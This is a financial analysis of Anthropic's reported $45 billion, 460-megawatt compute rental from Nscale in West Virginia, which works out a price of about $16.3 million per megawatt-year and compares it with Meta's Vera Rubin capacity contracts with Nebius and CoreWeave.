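# What Anthropic pays Nscale per megawatt, compared with Meta's contracts with Nebius and CoreWeave

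## What Anthropic agreed to rent from Nscale

In August 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, agreed to rent computing capacity from Nscale, a London company that builds data centers and fills them with Nvidia chips. The deal is worth about $45 billion over six years for roughly 460 megawatts at a site in West Virginia. The industry measures rented computing in megawatts, a unit of electrical power, because the power supply limits how many chips a building can run. To compare contracts, we can divide the dollars by the megawatts and the years. Here that gives about $16 million per megawatt per year, the same figure as in 22V Research (2026). Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, signed two contracts of this general kind in 2026, one with Nebius and one with CoreWeave.

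Nscale, Nebius and CoreWeave are neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out large clusters of AI chips. The older clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell storage, databases and many other services. CoreWeave, based in New Jersey, began as a cryptocurrency miner, and Nebius, based in Amsterdam, came out of the breakup of the Russian search company Yandex. Both depend on a few very large customers. Microsoft supplied about 67 percent of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue, and Microsoft and Meta together supply about half of Nebius's, according to Bloomberg figures cited by 李 in *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*.

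Nscale has far less revenue than either. It was spun off from an Australian company, Arkon Energy, and has used its present name only since May 2024. In the first half of 2026 it took in $140.6 million and lost $1.02 billion, according to the prospectus for its planned stock market listing (Rijo 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*). By November it had $5.5 billion of debt (Dina 2026, *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*). Spread evenly over six years, Anthropic's payments would come to about $7.4 billion a year, about 26 times Nscale's annual revenue at its first-half pace. Anthropic is a much larger business, with revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Even so, the Nscale payments would equal about a third of what Anthropic was then spending on computing.

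### What a neocloud sells

A neocloud charges a single price that covers the chips, servers, network cables, building, electricity, cooling and staff. The customer connects remotely and runs its models.

Renting an empty data center differs from the Nscale deal because the tenant gets a building with power and cooling but has to find the chips elsewhere. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* counts one such lease among Anthropic's commitments, a twenty-year agreement for roughly 401 megawatts in Kentucky recorded by TeraWulf, a data center developer. That lease is nearly as large as the Nscale deal and more than three times as long. Buildings and substations last for decades, while AI chips lose much of their value within several years, so suppliers tend to write shorter contracts when they include chips. Nscale's contracts average 5.7 years, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed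 Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*. The price per megawatt for an empty building should be far lower than Nscale's, so the two make a poor comparison.

Anthropic also leases chips itself, under a program it calls Anthropic Direct, and places them in dedicated buildings that other companies operate for it. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic commits to the building first and to the chips later. With a neocloud, it makes both commitments at once, and the neocloud has to raise the money for the hardware. A supplier's capital cost per megawatt is what it spends on chips, buildings and power equipment for each megawatt it rents out. The rent has to recover that cost within the contract's few years unless the supplier can count on renting the same machines again afterwards.

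Journalists mostly describe the Nscale contract in property terms. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale* calls Anthropic "the tenant", and Il Sole 24 Ore reports that it plans to "lease" the capacity. These terms are fine in everyday English, as long as the reader remembers that the rent covers working computers as well as the space they stand in.

Accountants define a lease more narrowly. Under US rules, a contract contains a lease if the customer controls the use of an identified asset. Roughly, this means that the customer decides how to use particular machines and takes nearly all the benefit from them, and that the supplier has no practical right to swap them for others. Otherwise, the customer is buying a service. A neocloud contract can be either. A contract that reserves a building full of chips for one customer looks rather like a lease, even though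 the customer's engineers use it as a cloud service.

Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), reports purchase commitments and leases separately. At June 30, 2026, Anthropic had about $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments and about $321.4 billion of leases signed but not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub. Neither total includes the Nscale deal, which came eight weeks later. It would belong with the further $245 billion or so of minimum obligations that Anthropic took on after June, and Global Data Center Hub does not assign it to a class. A later amendment combines purchases and leases into a total of $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The Nscale deal is equivalent to about 5 percent of that.

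Some commitments to pay for capacity are firmer than others. Under a take-or-pay clause, the customer must pay for the capacity the supplier delivers, even if the customer doesn't use it. Anthropic has accepted take-or-pay terms in some of its dedicated power and data center arrangements, though Global Data Center Hub does not connect those terms with Nscale. A purchase backstop is a promise to buy whatever capacity the supplier fails to sell to others, so the customer may end up paying a great deal or nothing. Part of Meta's arrangement with Nebius works this way. Both kinds of commitment carry counterparty risk, which is the risk that the other party to a contract does not pay or deliver.

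### The site and the signing

The site is the Monarch Compute Campus in Mason County, West Virginia. Nscale (2026) announced in March that it would acquire the campus by buying its developer, American Intelligence & Power Corporation. The campus covers up to 2,250 acres, and Nscale said its microgrid, a local power system with its own generators, could reach 8 gigawatts or more. Three buildings are currently planned, with a total of 1.35 gigawatts, or about 450 megawatts each, and Anthropic's share of about 460 megawatts is to be in the first, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO*.

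Before Anthropic, Microsoft had planned to rent capacity there. It signed a letter of intent on the day of the acquisition covering 430,000 graphics processors (the chips that do most AI computation), according to Aker's *Nscale to acquire American Intelligence & Power Corporation* (2026). The letter was for up to 1.35 gigawatts, but Microsoft withdrew in the summer. At the same ratio of chips to power, Anthropic's 460 megawatts would power about 147,000 processors. This is only a rough estimate, since Anthropic's installation may have a different layout.

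The chips are to come from Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, which follows Blackwell and pairs a Vera central processor with Rubin graphics processors. Verdict reports that they should begin powering Anthropic's services in late 2027. The handover will probably be gradual from then, because a campus of this size usually comes into service in blocks. The reports do not give a date by which all 460 megawatts should be running.

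Anthropic and Nscale signed four agreements on August 25, 2026, without announcing them. Bloomberg reported the deal on August 26, citing unnamed sources, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Escalates Cloud Spending With $45 Billion Nscale Agreement*. That day, Aker, a Norwegian investment company whose second-largest holding is Nscale, published a regulatory notice. Aker (2026) stated that Nscale had signed a major contract, worth around $45 billion in total, for AI computing capacity at Monarch with an "undisclosed customer". The notice did not give the capacity in megawatts, the length of the contract or the type of chip.

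The contract's value was official a few weeks before the customer's identity was. Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract* carefully separates what Aker had confirmed from what a source had told Reuters. Nscale confirmed the customer on September 18 by naming Anthropic in its prospectus. Anthropic's own prospectus followed on October 26 and describes extensive commitments to Nscale, Resvoll (2026) reports in *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale*.

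The capacity figure is less well sourced than the dollar figure. w.media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 45 billion AI compute deal with Nscale* (2026) reports the capacity first as "over 400 MW" and then, citing CNBC's confidential sources, as around 460 MW. The two figures are compatible, and several newsrooms used 460. But because that figure comes from unnamed sources, any price per megawatt based on it is uncertain too.

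### "$45 billion" and "up to about $44.6 billion"

Nscale says in its prospectus that payments under the four agreements could reach about $44.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026). Aker and the newspapers gave $45 billion, which appears to be the same figure rounded.

The words "up to" matter more. Both numbers are a contract value, meaning everything the customer would pay over the whole term if the supplier delivered in full. Nscale collects the maximum only if it hands over the capacity and keeps it available. Contract value is a long way from revenue, and Nscale's own totals show how long: of the $103.4 billion in contracts it reported at August 31, only about $2.6 billion was active, as EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026) reports. (TCV stands for total contract value.)

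The maximum is still the right starting figure for calculating a price per megawatt, because it corresponds to the full 460 megawatts. If Nscale delivered only half the capacity and Anthropic paid only half the maximum, the price per megawatt would be the same. It would fall if Anthropic could withhold more than a proportional share of the payment for outages or late delivery, but the public descriptions don't give enough detail to tell whether it can.

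### Whether all four agreements concern the same 460 megawatts

The dollars and megawatts used to calculate a price per megawatt must also cover the same purchase. The $44.6 billion covers four agreements, but the 460 megawatts comes from reports of a single six-year deal. If any of the four agreements includes capacity outside the first building, dividing $44.6 billion by 460 megawatts would overstate the price per megawatt.

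Published accounts don't establish whether the $45 billion reported in the press covers all four agreements. The close match between the totals is some evidence that it does, since Bloomberg's sources and Aker arrived at that figure before Nscale disclosed that there were four.

Nscale's totals before and after the signing give a rough check. Early in August it had 831 megawatts and $51 billion under contract, according to Dina (2026), in *Nscale targets a US IPO on a $51bn contract backlog*. By August 31 it had 1.37 gigawatts and $103.4 billion, according to EconoTimes' account of the prospectus. Unless Nscale dropped other contracts in those weeks, the Anthropic agreements should cover no more than the increase of about 540 megawatts. They probably cover less, because contract value rose by about $52.4 billion, which is $7.8 billion more than Anthropic's maximum, so Nscale seems to have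 signed other business too. If all the new business cost the same per megawatt, Anthropic's share would be about 459 megawatts.

That is very close to the reported number, but the match may be a coincidence. The other contracts may have had quite different prices and lengths, the $51 billion is rounded, and Nscale may not have counted both totals the same way. The ceiling of 540 is more reliable than the figure of 459. At the ceiling, the price per megawatt would be about 15 percent lower than the usual calculation gives.

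In October, CNBC reported that Anthropic and Nscale were discussing a second deal, also worth about $45 billion, for another 460-megawatt data center at the West Virginia site, according to EconoTimes. If one more building costs about $45 billion, the first $45 billion probably covers one building too. However, the second deal was still under discussion, and CNBC had the information from one person. On balance, the four agreements seem likely to divide up the same 460 megawatts, perhaps into blocks or phases. At least one has its own terms, under which Anthropic must accept a block of capacity before payment is due.

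### What a contracted megawatt measures

The 460 megawatts are contracted megawatts, the electrical capacity that the supplier sets aside for the customer. The figure could be IT load, which is the power that reaches the computers, or facility power, which also includes cooling and electrical losses. A plausible ratio for a modern site is 1.2 megawatts of facility power for every megawatt of IT load. At that ratio, 460 megawatts of IT load would require 552 megawatts of facility power. If the 460 megawatts are instead facility power, only about 383 megawatts reach the computers, and Anthropic gets a sixth less computing for the same money.

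The reports also leave unclear whether the capacity is IT load or the facility total. w.media, following CNBC, refers to 460 megawatts of "compute capacity", which sounds like IT load. Channel Insider refers to power capacity from the first building, which could be the facility total. Neither phrase looks like a deliberate technical choice, so the wording is weak evidence for either reading.

A megawatt-year is one megawatt of capacity available to the customer for one year, regardless of how much power the chips draw. If all 460 megawatts are available for the full six years, Anthropic will receive 2,760 megawatt-years. It will receive fewer if Nscale hands over the building in stages and the rental periods all end on the same date.

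## From $45 billion to a price per megawatt-year

The calculation needs only the contract value, the capacity and the length of the contract:

$45 billion ÷ (460 megawatts × 6 years) = $45 billion ÷ 2,760 megawatt-years ≈ $16.3 million per megawatt-year

Using the prospectus's more exact figure of $44.6 billion gives a price of $16.2 million per megawatt-year. Rounding in the capacity figure has a similarly small effect. If "around 460" means anything from 455 to 465 megawatts, the price at $45 billion is between $16.1 million and $16.5 million.

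The calculation assumes that Nscale supplies all 460 megawatts for six full years and that Anthropic pays the maximum. It also counts a dollar paid in 2033 the same as a dollar paid in 2027, which understates the cost of a contract with early payments relative to one with late payments.

### The same price in other units

Without dividing by the number of years, the price is about $98 million per megawatt over the whole term. The press often uses this measure, but it only works for comparing contracts of equal length. A twelve-year contract at the same annual price would come to about $196 million per megawatt and look twice as expensive.

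Data center landlords usually quote rent per kilowatt per month. A megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts, so $16.3 million per megawatt-year is about $1,360 per kilowatt per month. This price includes the computers, which a landlord's quote does not.

A year has 8,760 hours, so the price works out to $1.86 per hour for each kilowatt of capacity. Electricity costs large American users a few cents per kilowatt-hour, so nearly all of the $1.86 pays for other things, mostly chips.

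### From megawatts to chips

Anthropic wants the power to run chips, in this case graphics processors, so the price is most concrete when given per chip-hour. Each chip also needs a share of a central processor, memory and network switches, which draw power too. If a chip and its share of this equipment draw 3 kilowatts, an hour costs 3 × $1.86, or about $5.60. This estimate rises or falls in proportion to the number of kilowatts assumed per chip.

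At the end of August, Nscale had about 461,000 chips running or under contract, and EconoTimes gives the capacity as 1.37 gigawatts, or just under 3 kilowatts per chip. At the same ratio, Anthropic's 460 megawatts would power about 155,000 chips, and Anthropic would pay roughly $5.50 per chip-hour.

This average is probably a little low for Anthropic's building, because it mixes Vera Rubin with older chips that draw less power. Nscale had nearly 289,000 chips running or under contract before the Anthropic deal, of which 194,000 were Vera Rubin, according to The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Cuts Fourth Nscale Deal With Texas AI Data Center* (2025) reported that Nscale planned to install about 104,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, from the older Blackwell generation, in Texas on up to 240 megawatts, or only about 2.3 kilowatts each.

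Counting only what Nscale added during August excludes most of the older chips. The additions were about 172,000 chips and 539 megawatts, or 3.13 kilowatts per chip. Anthropic's contract probably makes up most of the increase, so this figure should be closer to the right one than the company-wide average.

Two other Nscale projects use only Vera Rubin chips. The figures for Microsoft's abandoned West Virginia plan in The Next Web's *Nscale signs 1.35GW Microsoft LOI for a West Virginia AI campus* (2026) work out to 3.14 kilowatts per chip. In Portugal, Nscale is to install more than 66,000 of the chips for Microsoft and is investing in a second building of 200 megawatts (Nscale, 2026). This works out to about 3 kilowatts per chip if all the chips go in that building and fill it, which the announcement doesn't fully confirm.

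Rack power provides a check that doesn't depend on Nscale. Nvidia sells Vera Rubin in a rack called the NVL72, which holds 72 graphics processors (GPUs) plus central processors and switches. Nvidia's guidance for planning site power uses a maximum of 227 kilowatts per rack, or 3.15 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, 460 megawatts would power about 146,000 GPUs, which works out to $5.90 per GPU-hour.

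Dividing the building's power by the processor's rating alone would overstate the number of chips, because everything else in the racks needs power too. The processor is reportedly rated at 2.3 kilowatts, up from 1.8, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*. At 2.3 kilowatts, the calculation would give 200,000 chips at $4.30 per hour each.

The actual number of chips could be higher than 146,000. Operators can run the racks at a lower power setting, estimated at about 190 kilowatts per rack. Spheron, which rents out graphics processors, traces both this estimate and a 230-kilowatt maximum to one analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo. Kuo's maximum is close to Nvidia's own figure of 227 kilowatts, so his lower estimate is somewhat credible too. At 190 kilowatts per rack, 460 megawatts would power about 174,000 chips, at a price of $4.90 per chip-hour. Nvidia also says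 that the racks at a site rarely all peak at once, and it offers software for using the spare power. If Nscale used this software to fit 10 percent more chips into the same 460 megawatts, the price per chip-hour would fall by about 9 percent.

But a working cluster also needs storage, more networking and cooling outside the processor racks. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes a complete unit of 1,152 chips with a power limit of 5 megawatts. Its sixteen racks draw at most 3.6 megawatts, and the rest presumably covers the supporting equipment and a safety margin. If Anthropic's 460 megawatts has to cover all of that, it would power only about 106,000 chips, at $8.10 per hour each.

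| Basis for the estimate | Kilowatts per chip | Chips on 460 megawatts | Price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack at the lower power setting | 2.64 | 174,000 | $4.90 |
| All of Nscale's contracts | 2.97 | 155,000 | $5.50 |
| Nscale's project in Portugal | 3.03 | 152,000 | $5.60 |
| Nscale's growth in August 2026 | 3.13 | 147,000 | $5.80 |
| Microsoft's plan for the same campus | 3.14 | 147,000 | $5.80 |
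| Rack at maximum power | 3.15 | 146,000 | $5.90 |
| Complete unit with supporting equipment | 4.34 | 106,000 | $8.10 |

The best estimate seems to be between $5.50 and $6. The agreement between the middle rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nscale may have calculated its own chip counts from the same rack rating.

### Comparison with Nscale's older contracts

Public hourly rates for AI chips mostly apply to small, short rentals, where the customer pays extra for being able to leave. The prices Nscale has charged for other large, multi-year contracts are a better comparison.

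In 2025 Microsoft agreed to rent capacity at a Norwegian data center for five years for $6.2 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Sacra, which researches private companies, puts Microsoft's Norwegian contract with Nscale at 52,000 chips. If this is the same contract, Microsoft pays about $2.70 per chip-hour. SiliconANGLE's *Nscale inks 200,000-GPU data center contract with Microsoft* (2025) describes a larger contract, worth up to $24 billion for about 200,000 chips, which is also about $2.70 per chip-hour if the term is five years.

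Anthropic's price is about twice Microsoft's. The chips are different, so this doesn't mean that Anthropic got a bad deal. Judging by the Texas site, a Vera Rubin chip needs about 37 percent more power than a GB300, and it should do considerably more work in an hour. The prices also come from different years, and Microsoft is a safer customer for a lender to rely on. To separate these effects, we would need to know how much useful computing each chip does on Anthropic's models, and there is no public figure for that. I would therefore use the chip-hour estimate to check that $16.3 million is a sensible order of magnitude, and compare contracts by price per megawatt-year.

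### How the unknowns move the price

The largest uncertainty is whether the 460 megawatts is IT load or facility power. If it is facility power and 80 percent reaches the computers, Anthropic gets 368 megawatts of computing, and the price rises to $20.4 million per megawatt-year of IT load. The price would be $17.9 million if the site matched the Portuguese site's target of 1.1 megawatts of facility power per megawatt of IT load, but the Portuguese site uses seawater for cooling, which isn't available in West Virginia.

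Microsoft's plan for the campus hints at which reading is right. At 227 kilowatts per rack, 430,000 chips need 1.36 gigawatts, almost exactly the 1.35 gigawatts in the plan. That leaves nothing for cooling, so the 1.35 gigawatts looks like IT load. In its press release, Nscale (2026) also called it "AI compute capacity" and planned 2 gigawatts of gas generators, enough to run cooling as well. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a site without a grid connection needs spare generators anyway, and at the lower setting of 190 kilowatts per rack, the chips would need only 1.13 gigawatts, leaving a plausible 19 percent on top for cooling and losses. IT load still seems more likely, since the 227-kilowatt figure comes from Nvidia and the 190-kilowatt figure from one analyst.

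The price also depends on when the capacity arrives. If it arrives evenly over the first year, the contract ends on a fixed date and the total payment stays at $45 billion, Anthropic has half the capacity on average during that year. It loses 230 megawatt-years, which raises the price to $17.8 million per megawatt-year. Under at least one of the four agreements, a gradual start shouldn't raise the price, because the service term for each block starts only when Anthropic accepts it, according to EconoTimes. If every block runs for its own six years, the price stays at $16.3 million.

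Any prepayment would raise the effective price, because Anthropic would lose the use of that money sooner. For example, if Anthropic paid a tenth of the total one year before service began and the rest evenly over six years, the deal would be equivalent, at a 10 percent annual cost of capital, to even payments of $17.0 million per megawatt-year. There is no public sign of a large prepayment, and Nscale still has to raise most of the construction money itself.

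Anthropic might pay for electricity separately. That would add about $0.6 million per megawatt-year and bring the total to $16.9 million, assuming a price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, computers running at full load, and another 20 percent for cooling and losses. Nscale's prospectus describes its take-or-pay contracts as giving customers a predictable fixed price, which suggests that the rent includes electricity, although a contract can fix the rent and still pass on fuel costs.

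The words "up to" could instead imply a lower price. If Nscale delivered 95 percent of the capacity and penalties cut Anthropic's payments to 90 percent, the price would drop to $15.4 million. It would drop further, to $13.9 million, if the four agreements covered 540 megawatts, the most that Nscale's reported growth in August allows.

| Assumption | Price per megawatt-year |
|---|---|
| Base case: $45 billion, 460 megawatts, six full years | $16.3 million |
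| Contract value of $44.6 billion | $16.2 million |
| Facility power, with 80 percent reaching the computers | $20.4 million |
| Capacity arrives evenly over the first year, fixed end date | $17.8 million |
| Both of the previous two | $22.2 million |
| A tenth of the total prepaid a year early | $17.0 million |
| Electricity billed separately at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour | $16.9 million |
| 95 percent delivered, 90 percent paid | $15.4 million |
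| Agreements cover 540 megawatts | $13.9 million |

Most of the plausible corrections raise the price, but $16.3 million is still the best single number to use. Comparing the contracts requires treating them all alike, and the announcements of the other contracts rarely give enough detail to make the same corrections.

### The second deal

The October talks about another 460 megawatts for about $45 billion would provide a second price from the same seller, customer and site. Bloomberg first reported the talks, and Reuters attributed the $45 billion figure to a person familiar with the matter, as quoted in Slashdot's *Nscale, Anthropic In Talks For New $45 Billion AI Cloud Deal* (2026).

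The two companies don't appear to have signed the new $45 billion contract. Nscale's amended prospectus of November 12 still puts Anthropic's contract at up to about $44.6 billion, according to Dina. It gives $105.8 billion for all of Nscale's running and signed contracts, only $2.4 billion more than at the end of August, so that total can't include the new contract. On December 4, 东方财富网's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026) reported that Nscale was considering delaying its stock market listing until the first quarter of 2027, and it mentioned only the original Anthropic contract.

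The accounts of the talks don't include a term for the second deal. If it also ran for six years, its price would be the same $16.3 million per megawatt-year. Over five years the price would be $19.6 million, and over seven, $14.0 million. The matching totals suggest that the companies were using the August contract as a template, so the second figure is weak evidence of what another customer would pay. It also suggests that Nscale wasn't asking for much more in October than in August, even though investors had become more worried about neoclouds' debts in the meantime. CoreWeave's shares fell 28 percent and Nebius's 27 percent in the month before October 20, according to EconoTimes.

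## What Meta buys from Nebius and CoreWeave, and at what price

Meta signed its contracts with Nebius and CoreWeave in March 2026, about five months before Anthropic signed with Nscale. Both include Vera Rubin chips and last five or six years, so they resemble Anthropic's deal fairly closely. Neither supplier's press release gives the megawatts or names a site, so we can't compute an exact price per megawatt. We can work out how many megawatts Meta would need to receive for its price per megawatt to match Anthropic's, and then estimate Meta's price from what the two suppliers disclose about the rest of their business.

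### Nebius: $12 billion of dedicated capacity

Meta was already a Nebius customer. In November 2025 it agreed to a five-year contract worth about $3 billion, and Nebius told shareholders the contract would have been larger if Nebius had had more capacity, according to TechInformed. Nebius planned to install the equipment within three months. Quartr's *Nebius Group (NBIS) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) shows that it had delivered all of it by February 2026.

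Nebius (2026) announced a much larger agreement on March 16, 2026. Nebius will provide Meta with $12 billion of dedicated capacity at several locations over five years, using one of the first large installations of Vera Rubin. Spread evenly, that would be $2.4 billion a year. Nebius plans to start delivering in early 2027. It reported data center delays in November, according to Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026), but it isn't clear whether they affect Meta's sites.

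The agreement also commits Meta to buy up to $15 billion of capacity in other Nebius clusters. Nebius intends to sell that capacity to other customers, and Meta buys whatever is left. The two amounts add up to the "up to approximately $27 billion" in the announcement. In a regulatory filing on the same day, Nebius (2026) described the $15 billion part as a separate order. The filing also mentions discounts on the monthly fee if Nebius delivers late, so Meta might pay somewhat less than the full contract value.

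### How the purchase backstop works

Meta pays for, and gets to use, whatever part of the $15 billion of capacity Nebius doesn't sell to other customers. If Nebius sells two thirds of it, for example, Meta pays about $5 billion for the remaining third.

This resembles a put option, the right to sell something at an agreed price. Nebius has an incentive to sell to other customers when they pay more than Meta would, and to Meta when they pay less. So Meta is most likely to have to buy when it could rent the same computing for less elsewhere.

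The promise therefore costs Meta something even though it receives computing for its money. As an illustration, suppose Meta has to take a third of the capacity, for $5 billion, when market prices are 40 percent below the agreed price. It then overpays by $2 billion, or 17 percent of the $12 billion contract. If the chance of this is one in five, the expected cost is $400 million, or about 3 percent of the contract. This cost probably belongs in the price of the dedicated capacity, because Nebius states that Meta made the promise "in connection with access" to the Vera Rubin installations. Meta seems to have made it partly to get the new chips early.

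Nvidia made a similar promise to CoreWeave in September 2025, agreeing to buy up to $6.3 billion of its unsold capacity until April 2032, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*. Nvidia benefits because it sells CoreWeave its chips. Meta presumably made its promise because it wants computing anyway and can probably use any surplus.

Journalists and analysts often add the backstop to the rent. Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Up to $27 Billion on Nebius AI Infrastructure* (2026) leads with the total, although it explains that Nebius is building the capacity behind $15 billion of it for third-party customers. S&P Global (2026) counts the whole $27 billion among more than $45 billion of long-term agreements that Nebius has "secured".

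Nebius's accounts, however, appear to exclude the $15 billion backstop. On March 31, 2026, two weeks after the Meta announcement, Nebius had $33.6 billion in remaining performance obligations (revenue from signed contracts that it has yet to earn), according to 24/7 Wall St. Its Microsoft contract is worth at least $17.4 billion. Adding $3 billion for Meta's 2025 contract and $12 billion for the new one gives $32.4 billion, which leaves a plausible $1.2 billion for all other customers. Including the backstop would bring the total for Microsoft and Meta to $47.4 billion, far more than Nebius reported.

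The timing of the revenue is also consistent with the $33.6 billion excluding the backstop. Nebius expects to earn 39 percent of that sum in the third and fourth years, or about $6.6 billion a year. If the Microsoft contract and both Meta contracts run for five years, they would bring in about $6.5 billion a year without the backstop and $9.5 billion with it.

Counting the backstop as rent would distort the price per megawatt. If the dedicated capacity were 160 megawatts, $12 billion over five years would be $15 million per megawatt-year. Dividing the full $27 billion by the same 160 megawatts would give $33.8 million, because the extra money pays for other clusters. Including those clusters' megawatts would correct the mismatch, but it would also count a lot of capacity that Meta may never use. Constellation Research's *Nebius’ Q2 revenue boom* reports that Nebius's chief executive, Arkady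 Volozh, said in August that the company could already sell all of its 2027 capacity. Meta may therefore buy little or nothing under the backstop at first, though demand in 2030 is much harder to predict.

### CoreWeave: $21 billion in two parts

Meta buys from CoreWeave under a December 2023 master services agreement, which sets general terms for a series of orders. In a new order signed on March 31, 2026, Meta committed to pay about $21 billion, provided that CoreWeave delivers the capacity and keeps it available, according to CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Either side can end the agreement for cause, which usually means a serious breach by the other.

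The $21 billion pays for new capacity until December 20, 2032, and for additional capacity until April 10, 2032, which Meta obtained by exercising an option in an earlier order. CoreWeave does not say how much of the total is for each.

The earlier order is probably the one CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025. After the new deal, CoreWeave held $35 billion of Meta contracts, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave, Meta Strike Latest $21 Billion Deal for AI Computing* (2026), which leaves about $14 billion for the older business. If CoreWeave and Meta agreed on the option's terms in 2025, Meta is paying 2025 prices for part of the capacity, and it is unlikely to have exercised the option if those prices were above market rates.

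In its press release, CoreWeave (2026) describes dedicated capacity at several locations, including "some of the initial deployments" of Vera Rubin. The capacity may therefore include other chips, whereas Nebius describes all of its dedicated capacity as Vera Rubin. Meta will use CoreWeave's capacity for inference, or running finished models to answer users' requests. Older chips can do much of this work, and it is easier to divide among sites than training, in which thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly.

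CoreWeave gives no start date, but The Next Web's *Meta commits another $21 billion to CoreWeave* (2026) puts it in 2027. If all the capacity is available from January 2027, the new part runs for almost six years and the option part for about five years and three months.

Meta doesn't appear to have announced another contract with either company later in 2026. The Energy Mag reports that Nebius signed four large contracts in the second quarter, with the AI developers Reflection and Cohere, an American AI laboratory, and a quantitative trading firm, and that CoreWeave added more than $25 billion of customer commitments early in the third quarter. Some of CoreWeave's new commitments could be Meta's.

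### How many megawatts would match Anthropic's price

At Anthropic's price of $16.3 million per megawatt-year, $12 billion buys about 147 megawatts for five years. Meta pays less per megawatt than Anthropic if Nebius is reserving more capacity than that for Meta, and more if Nebius is reserving less. A chip count from Nebius would be almost as useful as a figure in megawatts, because 147 megawatts would run about 47,000 graphics processors at the maximum rack power that Nvidia gives for Vera Rubin.

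Meta's $21 billion buys about 258 megawatts from CoreWeave over five years, or 215 over six. The break-even capacity is between these numbers because the two parts of the deal end on different dates. If each part accounts for half the money and both start in January 2027, the break-even is about 230 megawatts until the option part ends.

The table gives the megawatts that Meta would receive at other prices.

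| Price per megawatt-year | Nebius: $12 billion over five years | CoreWeave: $21 billion over five years | CoreWeave: $21 billion over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 240 MW | 420 MW | 350 MW |
| $12 million | 200 MW | 350 MW | 292 MW |
| $14 million | 171 MW | 300 MW | 250 MW |
| $16.3 million | 147 MW | 258 MW | 215 MW |
| $20 million | 120 MW | 210 MW | 175 MW |
| $25 million | 96 MW | 168 MW | 140 MW |

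### Evidence from Nebius's other contracts

Nebius publishes figures that come close to a price per megawatt. The four contracts it signed in the second quarter of 2026 bring in $20 million to $25 million a year per megawatt, compared with an average of about $12 million across its 2026 capacity, according to The Energy Mag. Meta's new contract starts in 2027, so it probably belongs to neither group.

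The average of $12 million is a reasonable lower limit for Meta's price. It comes from older contracts, mostly for older chips, and a megawatt of Vera Rubin should do considerably more computing. Nebius had little need to charge less, even for such a large customer, because it was already short of capacity when it signed Meta's first contract and had sold out for the first quarter of 2026 before it signed the second, as Quartr reports.

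The second-quarter prices probably overstate what Meta pays. Those contracts average a little over $1 billion each. At $22.5 million per megawatt-year, $1 billion pays for only about 15 megawatts for three years, and buyers of small amounts usually pay more per megawatt. Anthropic's price supports this. Anthropic signed after Nebius's four customers, in a rising market, but got a price 18 to 35 percent below theirs for a contract about forty times as large. Meta's $12 billion contract is between the two in size.

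Prices were also rising quickly. In August, Nebius's chief revenue officer, Marc Boroditsky, said a capacity auction had closed 15 percent above any price the company had seen before, according to Constellation Research. Nebius's management said on an earnings call, transcribed by Stock Alarm, that it was negotiating $40 million to $50 million per megawatt, and sometimes more, for rentals of up to six months. Those customers pay for immediate access, so their prices are a poor guide to the price of a five-year contract signed almost a year before delivery. But these short-term prices explain why Nebius holds some capacity back, and Meta's backstop may make that less risky.

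Meta therefore seems to be paying Nebius $12 million to $20 million per megawatt-year, which would give it between 120 and 200 megawatts. Nebius could supply either amount, since it expects to add more than a gigawatt a year from 2027, according to Euronext.

### Evidence from CoreWeave's revenue and backlog

CoreWeave's price per megawatt has to be estimated from company-wide totals. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports revenue of $3.66 billion for the third quarter of 2026. CoreWeave's active power, the amount switched on at its sites, rose from about 1.5 to 1.7 gigawatts during the quarter. At that pace, annual revenue would be $14.6 billion, or about $9.2 million per active megawatt.

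This is lower than customers' contract prices, because CoreWeave has to install and test equipment after the power comes on before it can charge for it. Nebius's figures can be used to estimate the gap. Nebius expects annualized revenue of $7 billion to $9 billion at the end of 2026, on 800 megawatts to 1 gigawatt of connected power. The midpoints give $8.9 million per megawatt, about a quarter less than the $12 million its contracts average. If the gap is the same at CoreWeave, its contracts also average around $12 million. This estimate is crude, since the two companies may define active and connected power differently.

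CoreWeave's backlog, the revenue that customers have committed to but it has not yet earned, gives a lower figure. At the end of September 2026, the backlog was $132.5 billion and CoreWeave had 4.6 gigawatts of contracted power, meaning electricity it had secured for its sites. Dividing the backlog by the power gives $29 million per megawatt, or $5.8 million a year if the contracts last five years on average. This figure is too low because contracted power includes power CoreWeave has not yet sold. A year earlier, it had 2.9 gigawatts under contract, with more than 1 gigawatt still available to sell.

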